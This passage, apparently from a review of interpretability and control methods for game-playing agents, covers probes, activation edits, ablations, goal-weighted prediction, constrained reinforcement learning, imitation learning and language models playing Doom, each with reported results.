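Finally, the Doom bots and the Quake III agent produce only action choices and numerical predictions, with no written reasoning. Some language models write out intermediate steps before they answer, which gives an observer something to check, although the text can be incomplete or misleading.

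### How a probe works

A probe is a simple classifier that reads one chosen fact about the game from the network's activations. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a Doom agent's memory records which way the opponent ran at the T-junction:

1. The agent plays many matches. At every decision, a program saves the agent's memory and the engine's record of the state.
2. The program labels each saved moment at the junction, with 1 if the opponent went left and 0 if it went right.
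3. It chooses a weight for each memory unit so that the weighted sum is high for moments labelled 1 and low for the others. The agent's own weights stay fixed.
4. It tests the finished probe on matches that it did not use in step 3.
5. For comparison, it fits another probe to the raw image, or to the memory of an untrained network.

The usual formula is p = 1/(1 + e^−(w·h + b)), where h is the memory, w and b are the probe's weights and bias, and p is the estimated probability that the opponent went left. If the memory has three units with values 0.9, −0.2 and 0.4, the weights are 2, −1 and 0.5, and b = −1, then w·h + b = 1.8 + 0.2 + 0.2 − 1 = 1.2, so p is about 0.77.

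The comparison in step 5 matters because a probe might compute the fact itself, even if the agent has not. A probe on the current image at the T-junction can do no better than chance, so if a probe on the memory does better, the memory must hold the information. Using a simple probe also reduces this risk, since a powerful classifier could extract facts that the agent's own later layers could not.

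Researchers often evaluate probes by the area under the ROC curve, or AUC. This is the chance that the probe gives a higher score to a random moment when the fact is true than to a random moment when it is false. Guessing gives an AUC of 50%, and a perfect probe reaches 100%. A probe that always answers "no" about a rare event has high accuracy but an AUC of only 50%.

### Game facts in the Quake III agent

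Jaderberg and colleagues wrote 40 yes-or-no questions about Capture the Flag, such as whether the agent had the flag. They asked each question about five points in time, from 20 frames in the past to 20 frames in the future, which gave 200 facts. The probes took as input the activity of both the fast and slow recurrent networks. The researchers used 4.5 million game situations, as many decisions as one player makes in 1,000 matches, and tested the probes on matches they had kept separate.

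The activity contained many kinds of facts, and those about the past were especially easy to read. The AUC for detecting whether both flags were lying away from their bases was 91%, compared with 70% for an agent trained by self-play with Quake III's own points. The screen displays some information about the flags, so the agent may not have had to remember all of this. But it still had to extract the information from an 84 by 84 pixel image, and nobody had trained it to answer the question.

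During training, facts about the agent's own base became readable first, followed by facts about the opponents' base and picking up the flag. Facts about tagging and the teammate became readable later.

The questions about the future are weaker evidence of planning than they seem. If one frame means one decision, 20 frames last only 1.3 seconds. An agent already running through the doorway of the opponents' base will soon be inside it, so a probe could succeed by detecting the agent's position and direction rather than a plan.

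Jaderberg and colleagues also looked for single units that each tracked one fact about the game. For each fact, a program searched 100 matches, or 450,000 decisions, for the unit and threshold that best separated true from false. They counted a unit as highly selective if its accuracy was above 97%. The full agent had four such units and the self-play agent had two. One of the full agent's units was active only when its teammate held the opponents' flag, and another showed whether an opponent held the agent's own flag. After 45,000 training matches, the network encoded such facts across many units. At around 200,000 matches, single units began to encode them instead.

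The 97% threshold is hard to judge without knowing how common each situation is. If a teammate holds the flag 3% of the time, a rule that always predicts "no" is 97% accurate. But the researchers also plotted each selective unit's activations for the different situations, and the values separated clearly.

The unit that tracks an opponent with the flag seems to draw on several sources of information rather than one fixed pattern of pixels. In one sequence, its saliency map highlighted the flag carrier, then both opponents, and then the on-screen display once the flag was back at its base.

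The agent's additional memory is easier to study, because researchers can look up where the agent was when it stored each item it retrieves. Early in a match on an indoor map, the agent mostly retrieved items stored along its recent path. Once it had found the entrances to both bases, it mainly retrieved items stored at those entrances, which would be useful for navigating an unfamiliar map.

### Readable facts and used facts

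Jaderberg and colleagues define an agent as having knowledge of a fact if a simple probe can read it accurately. This definition is practical, but it doesn't require the policy to use the fact. Suppose an agent's score for "attack" is 3h₁ + 0h₂, where h₁ is high when an enemy is in view and h₂ is high when the wall ahead is brown. A probe could read the wall's colour perfectly from h₂, although the colour has no effect on the decision to attack. Networks often carry such unused information because their early layers pass on much of the image. Even an untrained network passes on some of it, so the researchers included one in their comparison.

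To find out whether the agent uses a fact, a researcher has to change the activations and let the network finish its calculation. In the example, raising h₁ by 0.5 raises the attack score by 1.5, while raising h₂ changes nothing. Such an intervention is most convincing when the researcher predicts its effect beforehand and compares it with the effect of a random change of the same size. Without that comparison, it is hard to rule out that the edit simply disrupted the network. For the same reason, it is weaker evidence if the agent merely plays worse when a unit is switched off.

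Jaderberg and colleagues don't report interventions on their selective units. A natural test would be to activate the "teammate has the flag" unit when the teammate doesn't have the flag. If the agent then behaved as it normally does when a teammate has the flag, this would show that the unit influences the agent's decisions as well as indicating whether the teammate has the flag.

### DRLViz: a Doom agent's memory over time

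Probes require a researcher to choose in advance which facts to look for. DRLViz, a tool by Jaunet and colleagues, instead displays the whole memory so that people can search it for patterns. Each of the 128 memory units is a row and each time step is a column. Positive values are orange, negative values are blue and values near zero are grey. Below this, on the same time axis, the tool plots the agent's health, the items in view, its changes of direction and how evenly its probabilities are spread over the actions. Users can replay the video, select part of the route on a map, or sort the rows by how active they are or how much they change.

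Three experts each explored recordings for about 35 minutes. The agent had to collect four items in order: green armour, red armour, a health pack and the blue sphere. It died if it took one out of turn. There were no opponents.

One expert found two units that changed around the time the agent collected the health pack and then kept their values until the end of the episode. The expert interpreted them as a sign that the agent had collected the health pack and needed the sphere next. But the units became active four steps before the agent picked up the health pack, so they may have tracked the agent's approach to it instead. The expert also saw the agent turn right for almost 15 steps to leave a dead end, then later go back into it. The expert concluded that the memory did not record the dead end, though the agent might instead have stored it and failed to use it.

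Another expert's experience shows how easily a label can be wrong. One unit was blue until the green armour came into view and orange from then on, so the expert first labelled it "has seen the green armour". That label didn't fit other episodes, including one where the agent started with no armour in view and the unit was grey at first. The expert changed the label to "has seen an armour", then added that the unit also recorded whether the agent had collected the green one. More episodes might have required another revision.

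All three experts concluded that the agent dealt with one item at a time, and that its memory recorded which items it had collected rather than where it had seen the others. This conclusion fits the task, but they did not test it by changing the memory. One of the three had designed the agent and the task. Jaunet and colleagues present the findings as hypotheses for later experiments.

They did intervene in related work on reducing the memory. For an easier task, in which the agent has to collect health packs to survive, they took an agent with 512 memory units and, without retraining it, set the less active half to zero throughout play.

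| Average over 100 episodes | Full memory | Half memory |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Steps survived | 504.0 | 493.9 |
| Health packs collected | 37.6 | 37.9 |
| Poison collected | 4.3 | 4.7 |

The agent could evidently do without 256 of its units on this task. Individual units among them may still matter, because two units may hold the same fact and the agent may need one of them. The result also doesn't show that activity is a good guide to importance, since there was no comparison with removing a random half of the units. A companion interactive page lets users switch off parts of a memory and watch for mistakes such as hesitating, running in circles or bumping into walls.

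DRLViz can also load deathmatch recordings of Arnold, but Jaunet and colleagues show this only as a demonstration and report no findings about how Arnold's memory works.

### Blinding a CoinRun agent to one hazard

Hilton and colleagues went further with an agent that has no memory and chooses each action from a single 64 by 64 pixel image. In the third of its five convolutional layers, they found features that responded to coins, buzzsaws, enemies and other objects. To calculate how much each feature contributed to the agent's value estimate, they raised all the layer's activations from zero to their actual values in ten steps and added up each activation's effect on the estimate. The contributions sum to the difference between the agent's actual estimate and its estimate with the whole layer set to zero.

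This explained some of the agent's errors. The value estimate in this game is roughly the chance of finishing the level. It once jumped from 95% to 98% for a single step because the network mistook a curved yellow-brown shape in the background for a coin. Another time it fell from 94% to 85%, mainly because the network mistook the agent's own crouching figure for a buzzsaw. Neither error lasted long enough to affect the agent's behaviour.

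To test their labels, the researchers removed one feature from the network. If a is the list of activations at one position and v is the feature's direction, the edited network uses

a′ = a − (a·v / v·v)v

and keeps everything at right angles to v. In practice, this was nearly the same as switching off one channel, which is one of the layer's feature maps. The table shows the share of 10,000 levels that each version failed because of each hazard.

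| Version | Buzzsaw | Enemy moving left | Enemy moving right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 0.37% | 0.16% | 0.12% |
| Buzzsaw feature removed | 12.76% | 0.16% | 0.08% |
| Left-moving enemy feature removed | 0.36% | 4.69% | 0.97% |

Removing the buzzsaw feature made failures at buzzsaws 34 times as common and left other failures about the same. The second edit also raised failures involving enemies moving right, perhaps because enemies can turn round. This is strong evidence that the agent used the features to avoid these hazards. But when the researchers made the buzzsaws invisible, the original agent failed 32.20% of levels because of them. Removing the feature increased buzzsaw failures by only about 39% as much as making the buzzsaws invisible did, so the network must have other ways of detecting them.

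Coins and long walls both appear at the end of every training level, which limits what the value calculations can show about goal misgeneralisation. Hilton and colleagues point out that if the value should rise by 2% there, the network could add 1% for each, or add 3% for the coin and subtract 1% for the wall. Both splits give the same estimate whenever the coin and wall appear together, so a positive contribution from the coin doesn't show that the agent would seek a coin somewhere else.

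The features were much harder to understand in agents trained on few levels. On average, two researchers rated 20% of the features as understandable with 100 training levels, 14% with 1,000 and 84% with 100,000. These ratings were subjective. The share of unfamiliar levels that the agents completed rose from 63% to 99%. Hilton and colleagues suggest that varied training produces understandable features because it favours features that work in new situations over memorised details, but they call this idea "highly unproven".

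If they are right, the Quake III agent, which trained on randomly generated maps, should be easier to interpret than F1, which trained on two fixed maps. But F1 met its opponents in many positions, so its features for enemies might be clear even if its features for places were not.

### Moving the cheese inside a maze network

Langosco and colleagues had also trained agents to find cheese in mazes where it was always in or near the top right corner. When the cheese was elsewhere, the agents sometimes went to it and sometimes to the corner. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) examined one of these networks, which has 3.5 million weights and takes as input a 64 by 64 pixel colour image of the maze.

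They first studied its behaviour in about 5,000 mazes where the routes to the cheese and the corner diverged. The agent reached the cheese in 71.4% of them, so always predicting "cheese" would be right 71.4% of the time. A prediction based on three distances was right 82.4% of the time. The straight-line distance from the fork to the cheese mattered even after allowing for the length of the path, which suggests that cheese attracted the agent more when it was close in the image.

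About halfway through the network, the researchers found 11 channels out of 128 that were active at the cheese's location. They tested these channels by replacing their activations with ones recorded in a different maze. This changed the agent's most likely move at the fork in 40% of 200 mazes when the cheese was in a different place in the two mazes, and in 11% when it was in the same place. The channels therefore mainly conveyed the cheese's location, but also carried something else. Because the substitute activations come from real play, they are less likely to disrupt the network than invented numbers.

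The researchers then changed one of the layer's 32,768 activations to a high value, as if there were cheese at that point. The agent often went to the corresponding part of the maze and ignored the real cheese. To measure their control, they averaged the probability of the correct move along the direct path to each target. In small mazes the average was 0.647 when they edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all 11. At 0.647 per move, the agent has a 1.3% chance of following a ten-step path without deviating, though it may still arrive after a detour.

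Moving the real cheese worked better than any of the edits, so the network must have other routes for the same information. It was also harder to steer the agent to places far from the path to the top right corner. Other edits worked in only one direction. Mini and colleagues recorded the difference in activations between a maze with cheese and the same maze without it. Subtracting this difference made the agent less likely to go for the cheese, but adding it did not make the agent more likely to do so. A similar edit for the corner worked only when they added it. They had found part of the mechanism, but they couldn't predict all the effects of changing it.

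### Plans in a Sokoban agent

Sokoban is a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. Boxes can't be pulled, so one careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) tested whether an agent trained only with rewards makes plans. The agent sees the board as a grid of symbols instead of a picture. Its recurrent network has three layers, updates them three times before each move, and keeps 32 numbers per layer for every square.

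For each square, the researchers fitted one probe to predict the direction from which the agent would next enter it, and another to predict the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. Each probe could also predict that this would never happen. These probes did far better than probes fitted to the board itself, and the predicted directions usually formed routes from boxes to targets. When the researchers made the agent wait five steps before its first move, the predicted routes became more accurate, as one would expect if the agent were still working on a plan.

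They then intervened in puzzles with a short route, which the agent normally takes, and a long one. They added the probe's direction for "never" to squares on the short route, and its direction for the appropriate move at the start of the long one. The edit counted as a success only if the agent solved the puzzle by the long route.

| Edited layer | Agent's route: probe edit | Agent's route: random edit | Box's route: probe edit | Box's route: random edit |
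| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

Random edits of similar size often diverted the agent too, so a success rate of 30% would have been weak evidence. The probe edits succeeded much more often, which is good evidence that these activations guide the agent's choices many moves ahead. Bush and colleagues had to choose which facts to probe for, but the edits confirmed that those facts were good choices.

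Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, studied a similar network that sees a tiny colour image, with one pixel per square. They could read much of the plan without probes. Of the network's 96 memory channels, 59 held parts of the routes that the agent or the boxes would take. A typical channel was active on the squares from which a box would later move in a particular direction, such as right. Erasing what these 59 channels had stored from earlier steps lowered the share of puzzles solved by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37. Erasing 37 randomly chosen route channels still lowered it by 41.3%, so the larger number of channels does not explain the difference.

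Taufeeque and colleagues also worked out from the weights how the network builds a plan. Some weights extend a route one square at a time, forwards from a box and backwards from a target. Obstacles produce negative values that spread back along a blocked route and erase it, which lets another route replace it. The researchers used this understanding to get the agent to solve a 40 by 40 puzzle, although it had trained only on 10 by 10 boards, by multiplying the route-extending weights by 1.4. They could not label 21 of the 96 channels, and they describe their account as partial.

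### Single units or combinations

Many researchers expect individual neurons to mix unrelated concepts, so they look for meaningful combinations of neurons. The evidence from the game-playing agents is mixed. The selective units in the Quake III agent and the route channels in Sokoban each have a fairly clear role, but the CoinRun feature for coins and speed does not. Even if every unit had one clear role, researchers would still have to work out how the units combine to produce an action.

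### What would have to change for a shooter

The agents in the maze and Sokoban studies had a fixed view of the whole board, so each position in the edited layers corresponds to a particular place, and a researcher knows where to add imaginary cheese or block a route. In Doom, the same position in a feature map corresponds to a different place whenever the agent turns. An edit there might create an imaginary enemy on the left of the screen, but not one in the next room. Information about the next room would have to be in the recurrent memory, which usually has no spatial layout.

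It is also less clear what to look for. A Sokoban plan consists of pushes, and the researchers could list the possible pushes for every square. In a deathmatch, a plan might involve an opponent to chase, an item to collect or a corner to avoid, and other players can make it obsolete within a second. Useful probes would need the game engine's record of things the agent can't see, such as the positions of opponents behind walls.

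Researchers could start with the enemies that Doom agents seem to forget. They could fit probes to predict an opponent's direction half a second, one second and two seconds after it left the screen. If the probes still worked after two seconds but the agent didn't turn, the information would still be in its memory but its policy would have failed to use it. If the probes failed, the information would probably be gone, though it might be in a form that a simple probe can't read.

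The T-junction allows a direct intervention like the one in the maze. The researcher would save the agent's memory once after an opponent had run left and once after it had run right, then swap the two memories while the agent faced the same blank wall. If the agent turned the other way, something in its memory must have determined the turn. The researcher would have to restart the game from the same saved moments many times, because the policy is partly random and the opponents react to the agent. To check that the deciding information was the opponent's direction, they could swap only the part of the memory that the probe reads. F1 has no recurrent memory, so the equivalent test would swap the older images in its stack.

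## Changing and limiting what a trained agent does

Editing a network's activations can steer an agent, but only after long study of that particular network. A game designer usually wants something simpler, such as a Doom bot that wastes fewer rockets or leaves bystanders alone. *UBCL* (2025), a study of player behaviour in games, defines controllability as the extent to which a model can be made to reproduce specific behaviours. That definition leaves out side effects, so control here means getting a chosen change in behaviour without unwanted ones, which rules out a bot that saves rockets by never firing.

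### Why editing the reward is blunt

The obvious way to change an agent is to change its reward and retrain it. A designer can't adjust the ammunition penalty in a finished network, because training has spread the penalty's effects over all the weights. No one can calculate beforehand what policy a new reward will produce. Lample and Chaplot's agents went from firing constantly to never firing when the penalty was raised. Retraining can also alter behavior unrelated to the part of the reward that was changed.

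A hand-written rule takes effect at once and needs no training, but it covers only the situations its programmer thought of.

### Goal weights set at play time

IntelAct, which won the unknown-maps track in 2016, offers another way. Dosovitskiy and Koltun (2016), in *Learning to Act by Predicting the Future*, call its method Direct Future Prediction. The network receives the screen image, the agent's current ammunition, health and kill count, and a list of goal weights that say how much each of the three matters. For every action, it predicts how much each measurement will have changed after 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 steps. That makes 18 numbers per action, or 4,608 for the agent's 256 actions. The program then chooses the action with the highest weighted sum:

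a = argmaxₐ g · F(o, a, g)

Here o is the observation, including the measurements, F is the list of predicted changes, and g is the list of goal weights. Only the last three predictions affect the choice, and the one for 32 steps (3.7 seconds) counts twice as much as each of the other two.

Training needs no separate reward. The agent plays, starting with random moves. The program compares each prediction with what happened and adjusts the network to reduce the squared error.

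Suppose a wounded agent sees a monster ahead and a medikit to the left. The predictions below are made up, cover a single future moment and use a common scale.

| Action | Ammunition | Health | Kills | Score with goal weights (0.5, 0.5, 1) | Score with goal weights (0, 1, 0) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Attack | −0.2 | −0.3 | +0.6 | 0.35 | −0.30 |
| Turn left | 0 | +0.4 | +0.1 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
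| Move backward | 0 | −0.1 | 0 | −0.05 | −0.10 |

The agent attacks with the first set of goal weights and turns towards the medikit with the second, though nothing inside the network has changed. The example leaves out that the real predictions also depend on the goal weights, because what happens in the next few seconds depends on what the agent does.

Dosovitskiy and Koltun tested this in a maze full of monsters. They trained one version with fixed goal weights and two with weights that changed at random every episode. The table gives average ammunition, health and kills at the end of an episode, which lasted up to a minute. Health can fall below zero when the last hit is heavy.

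| Goal weights in the test (ammunition, health, kills) | Trained with fixed weights | Trained with weights from 0 to 1 | Trained with weights from −1 to 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5, 0.5, 1 (the fixed weights) | 83 / 97 / 34 | 92 / 97 / 32 | 49 / 94 / 29 |
| 0, 0, 1 (kills only) | 0 / −4 / 12 | 4 / 30 / 21 | 22 / 71 / 25 |
| 1, 1, −1 (avoid kills) | 29 / −2 / 0 | 22 / 4 / 0 | 89 / 84 / 0 |
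| −1, 0, 0 (use up ammunition) | 1 / −8 / 2 | 2 / −8 / 1 | 1 / −9 / 2 |
| 0, 1, 0 (health only) | 1 / 3 / 3 | 9 / 78 / 7 | 3 / 70 / 8 |

All three versions of the agent stopped killing when kills had a negative weight. The first two also ended with almost no health, even though health had a positive weight. Only the third, which had been trained with negative weights, avoided this.

In the kills-only row, every version made fewer kills than it did with the mixed weights. Likewise, every version ended with less health when only health counted. This is probably because the predictions reach less than four seconds ahead. Picking up ammunition that the agent will need in ten seconds doesn't raise its predicted kills, and killing a monster that will attack in ten seconds doesn't raise its predicted health. The mixed weights make up for this. Someone who raises one goal weight can therefore get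 less of what it stands for, and has to find this out by experiment, as with a reward. However, the experiment takes minutes of play instead of a new training run.

With the mixed weights, the method averaged 33.5 kills in this maze, against 5.6 for an actor-critic agent. In mazes with varied wall textures, the full version averaged 22.6 kills, while a version that predicted only kills at a single future moment averaged 5.0. The extra measurements give the network something to learn from at almost every step, even when kills are rare.

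A tester can check the agent's predictions against the game within seconds, which isn't possible with a single value estimate that mixes kills, damage and ammunition. But the layers that produce the predictions are as hard to interpret as those of any other agent. The goal weights also apply only to the three measurements, so no setting can make the agent spare a certain character or stop hiding in corners. Nor can any setting make it chase an opponent that has left the screen, because it has no memory.

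### A limit on costs

A penalty sets a price on unwanted behaviour, and an agent will pay it whenever the gain is larger. A constraint sets a limit instead. The game reports a cost separately from the reward, for example 1 for each bystander hurt, and training looks for a policy π that solves:

maximise V_r(π) subject to V_c(π) ≤ ξ

V_r is the expected return, V_c is the expected total cost and ξ is the limit. A common approach, the Lagrangian method, trains the agent on the reward minus λ times the cost and keeps adjusting λ:

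λ ← max(0, λ + η(V_c − ξ))

Suppose the limit is 5, the average cost is 9 and the step size η is 0.01. Then λ rises by 0.04, and each unit of cost subtracts more from the agent's reward. When the average cost drops below 5, λ falls again. The designer chooses the limit, and the program searches for the value of λ that achieves it.

*HASARD* (Tomilin, Fang and Pechenizkiy, 2025) presents six tasks of this kind, built on ViZDoom, each with three levels of difficulty. In one, the agent collects weapons without overloading itself, and in another it gathers items without stepping in lava. The closest to a deathmatch is Collateral Damage, where an agent with a rocket launcher stands still and has to hit fast, distant enemies without harming neutral characters nearby. The results are averages over five training runs.

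| Training method | Easiest level: reward | Easiest level: cost | Hardest level: reward | Hardest level: cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ignore the cost | 78.6 | 41.1 | 34.9 | 84.4 |
| Subtract the cost from the reward | 68.7 | 24.0 | 3.9 | 1.4 |
| Lagrangian method | 29.1 | 5.6 | 12.2 | 5.3 |
| Lagrangian method with a PID controller | 43.3 | 5.0 | 14.5 | 5.0 |

The limit appears to have been about 5, since the last two methods settle near that value. Subtracting the cost from the reward left the agent's cost far above the limit on the easiest level and made the agent so cautious on the hardest that it achieved almost nothing. The constrained methods came close to the limit on both. The plain method adjusts λ using only the excess cost accumulated over time. The PID controller, a standard device in engineering, also uses the size of the current excess and how fast the cost is changing.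 This gave higher rewards at a slightly lower cost.

Even so, the best constrained agent in the table earned 45% less reward than the unconstrained agent on the easiest level and 58% less on the hardest. Some of this loss came from poor learning. When Tomilin and colleagues divided the same amount of training among the three levels, from easiest to hardest, the reward on the hardest level rose from 11.5 to 15.3, with about the same amount of unsafe behavior. In a task where the agent collects health items and avoids poison, the reward on the hardest level nearly tripled.

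This kind of constraint limits the average cost across matches, so an agent that harms nobody in nine matches and incurs a cost of 50 in the tenth still meets a limit of 5. The benchmark also has stricter versions in which any violation has immediate consequences. Either way, the limit covers only what the designer has defined as a cost, and only the situations in training. The agent must also be retrained whenever the limit changes, though this is less of a burden than it was for F1, since each run of 500 million steps took about two hours on one machine.

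### Imitating human players

Designers can avoid rewards by training an agent on recordings of people playing. In behavioural cloning, the network learns to predict the action a person took from the image on the screen at that moment. It learns a well-aimed turn directly from the person's example, so it doesn't have to work out which earlier actions led to a later reward or discover shooting by accident.

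Pearce and Zhu (2021), in *Counter-Strike Deathmatch with Large-Scale Behavioural Cloning*, used behavioural cloning because Counter-Strike: Global Offensive runs too slowly for ordinary reinforcement learning, at about 200 frames a second compared with Doom's 7,000. They joined public matches as spectators and recorded 95 hours of play, following the best player on each server. The recordings did not include key presses, so a program inferred them from changes in data such as position and ammunition. They then trained the network further on about three hours of play by one person ranked in the top 10%.

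| Player | Kills per minute against medium bots | Kills per death against medium bots | Kills per minute against people | Kills per death against people |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Agent, public recordings only | 2.23 | 1.04 | 0.68 | 0.22 |
| Agent after further training | 3.72 | 2.09 | 1.43 | 0.59 |
| Casual player | 3.51 | 2.48 | 1.64 | 0.64 |
| Strong player | 7.80 | 4.33 | 4.27 | 2.34 |

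The comparison is rough because each human row comes from one person playing for ten minutes per setting, but the agent made about half as many kills against the bots as a person of the same rank as the player it copied. This fits the method's main weakness, which is that an agent trained to copy a player seldom plays better than that player and often plays worse.

The agent learned sensible habits that no one had rewarded, such as reloading at good moments and running along ledges. It also learned unwanted ones. It paused in the middle of turns, as people do when the mouse reaches the edge of its mat, and the version trained only on public recordings sometimes shot at chickens. It rarely reacted to the red marks that show a player is taking damage, because the game doesn't display them to spectators and so most of the recordings lacked them. Like the Doom bots, it soon forgot enemies that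 had gone behind cover.

Imitation agents also drift. A small mistake takes the agent into a situation that the human players it learned from never reached, where it has no good example to follow and makes further mistakes. The Counter-Strike agent got into a position it couldn't get out of about once every ten minutes, or once every 9,600 decisions.

The designer controls the agent's behaviour by choosing which recordings to train it on. Training on three hours of one person's play improved the agent's aim, but also shifted its routes around the map towards that person's. A designer who wants the aim without the routes has to find or record other play.

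Later models use far more data. Pixels to Play, the 2025 model by Yue and colleagues, copied its own previous actions and played poorly until they hid those actions from it. In *Scaling Behavior Cloning Improves Causal Reasoning*, Yue, Salia and colleagues (2026) trained its successor on more than 8,300 hours of recorded play. With more data and a separate part of the network for producing actions, the successor could see its previous actions again while relying much less on copying them, and it held keys down in a more human way. To reduce drift, people watched an early version play and took over when it got stuck. Their corrections made up less than 1% of the training data.

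The same recordings are now public, which makes it easier to train an agent on a different selection. *Cortex* (2026) describes a small Quake model trained on 475 hours of them. Once a separate image network has processed the frames, a training pass over half a million short clips takes 3.3 minutes on one consumer graphics card. A large pretrained model can also be a starting point for other games. *NitroGen* (Magne, Awadalla and colleagues, 2026) reports that training such a model further on an unfamiliar game gave success rates up to 52% higher, in relative terms, than training from scratch.

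### Instructions in words

Yue and colleagues wanted players to be able to type requests such as "play defensively". Their 2025 model could not follow such requests, but the 2026 version accepts text. The recordings of people playing contained no instructions, so the researchers used a commercial vision-language model to add them afterwards. These instructions, such as "move toward the skull gate", are guesses about what the person was trying to do. The policy then learned to produce the recorded actions when given that text.

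*From Game Generation to Game Playing* (2026) presents a model that learned from 150 hours of computer-generated demonstrations instead. It succeeded at 69.6% of tasks on OpenHA, a test of following instructions, compared with 64.5% for the best earlier game-playing model. Instructions therefore give useful but imperfect control over what it does. On ViZDoom maps it had not trained on, it scored 12.92, compared with 14.54 for a much larger model.

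General language models can also play Doom, with very uneven results. In *Playing DOOM with 1.3M Parameters*, Golchinfar, Vaziri and Marquardt (2026) compared four of them with a tiny network trained on two hours of one author's play, in a scenario where monsters approached from all sides. All five models received each frame as a grid of 40 by 25 text characters, along with a grid of distances supplied by the game engine.

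| Player | Episodes | Kills in total | Time per decision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Small imitation network | 10 | 178 | 0.03 s |
| Gemini Flash Lite | 10 | 8 | 0.9 s |
| Nemotron-120B | 5 | 3 | 8.9 s |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 3 | 2 | 13.3 s |
| GPT-4o-mini | 10 | 0 | 0.6 s |

The language models were not the strongest available at the time, and they had to read a picture made of punctuation marks. When each decision covered five times as many frames, the small network's lead over Gemini Flash Lite shrank to 10 kills to 5.

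GPT-4o-mini mostly turned on the spot. Golchinfar and colleagues call this evasion and say the model defaulted to self-preservation because their prompt listed the available actions but gave no objective. This is possible, but a model that couldn't find the monsters in the text would also turn on the spot. Adding "kill the monsters" to the prompt would be an easy way to distinguish these explanations, but they did not report trying it.

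A newer model did better with a more helpful set-up. *Claude Plays DOOM* (Skyforest, 2026) describes a hobby project by Andrea Ricci in which Claude Sonnet receives the actual frames, distance readings and a map of where it has been. The game advances only a few frames at a time. The model describes the scene mostly accurately, finds its way along corridors, opens doors and shoots enemies. The report gives no scores.

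A language model can play much worse when the game doesn't wait for its answers. In *ROAR*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) used a new shooter to test language models that accept images. On a level where the agent collects coins under fire from gun turrets, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.93 out of 1 when the game waited for each answer. When the game moved on every 40 milliseconds, it scored 0.16, below the 0.37 of a simple rule-based bot. A typical answer took 3.2 seconds, during which the game advanced about 80 steps.

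### Do words make a policy easier to verify?

Text instructions arguably make a trained agent easier to test. With F1, a tester could only watch and guess what the bot was pursuing. With an agent that accepts text, the tester can write down in advance what each instruction should do, then give the agent "attack" and "hold fire" while showing it the same screen. If the behaviour differs consistently, the words caused the difference. ViZDoom suits such tests because, as Wydmuch and colleagues note, the game runs identically each time in the modes where it waits for the agent. Any remaining randomness comes from the agent, and repeated trials can average it out.

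Passing these tests doesn't show how the agent interprets the words. If the skull gate always stood at the end of a lit corridor in the recordings, the agent may have learned that "move toward the skull gate" means "follow the light". CoinRun had the same problem with a reward instead of an instruction. The tester still has to think of moving the gate, but the instruction makes that experiment easier to design because it names the object to move.

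Stated reasons have a similar advantage. If a model writes "enemy on the left, turning left", the engine's labels show whether there was an enemy on the left. Golchinfar and colleagues told the models not to explain their choices, which is partly why GPT-4o-mini's turning is so hard to interpret. If it had written "no enemies in view" with a monster in front of it, that would have suggested poor perception.

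A model's description of the scene can be true without being the reason for its action. A model could correctly report an enemy on the left and turn left because it nearly always turns left. Likewise, the policy may not use a fact that a probe can read. Skyforest's report that the descriptions were mostly accurate is evidence of what the model could see, but little evidence of why it acted. A tester could check by changing the written reason to "enemy on the right" before the model chooses its action, or by removing the enemy and replaying the moment. If the action stays the same in both cases, the stated reason probably had little effect on it.

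An agent that uses language lets a tester form better hypotheses and run quicker experiments, but the experiments are still necessary. Producing the words also takes time. When Wang and colleagues added memory and step-by-step reasoning to Gemini 3.1 Pro, it played better in games that waited for its answer, but a typical answer took 5.9 seconds and it did worse at the fastest pace. The model in *From Game Generation to Game Playing* leaves out written reasoning to save time. A designer could have an agent write its reasons in slow tests and skip them in real matches, but the tests would then examine a different way of choosing actions from the one used in matches.
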